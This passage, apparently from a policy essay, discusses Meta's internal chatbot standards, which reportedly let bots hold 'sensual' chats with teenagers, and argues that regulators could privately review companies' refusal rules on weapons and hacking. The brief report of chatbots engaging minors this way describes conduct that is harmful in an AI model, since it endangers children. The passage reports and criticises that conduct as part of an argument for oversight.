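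For the same reasons, the case reveals little about how well Meta manages catastrophic risks, and it would be a mistake to rate the company's work on cyberattacks lower because of what its chatbots said to teenagers. But the same method could be applied to those risks, because AI companies also write internal instructions about which questions on biology or hacking a model should refuse. The software developer Simon Willison thought Meta's standards were among the best available documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave, and wished that companies published more of it (Willison (2025), in *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*). Publishing the rules on weapons in full would be unwise, but a regulator could read them in private. Hawley's list would be a starting point, since the drafts, the approvals and the reasons for each change would show whether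 a company's trainers were using the same rules that its spokesmen described.
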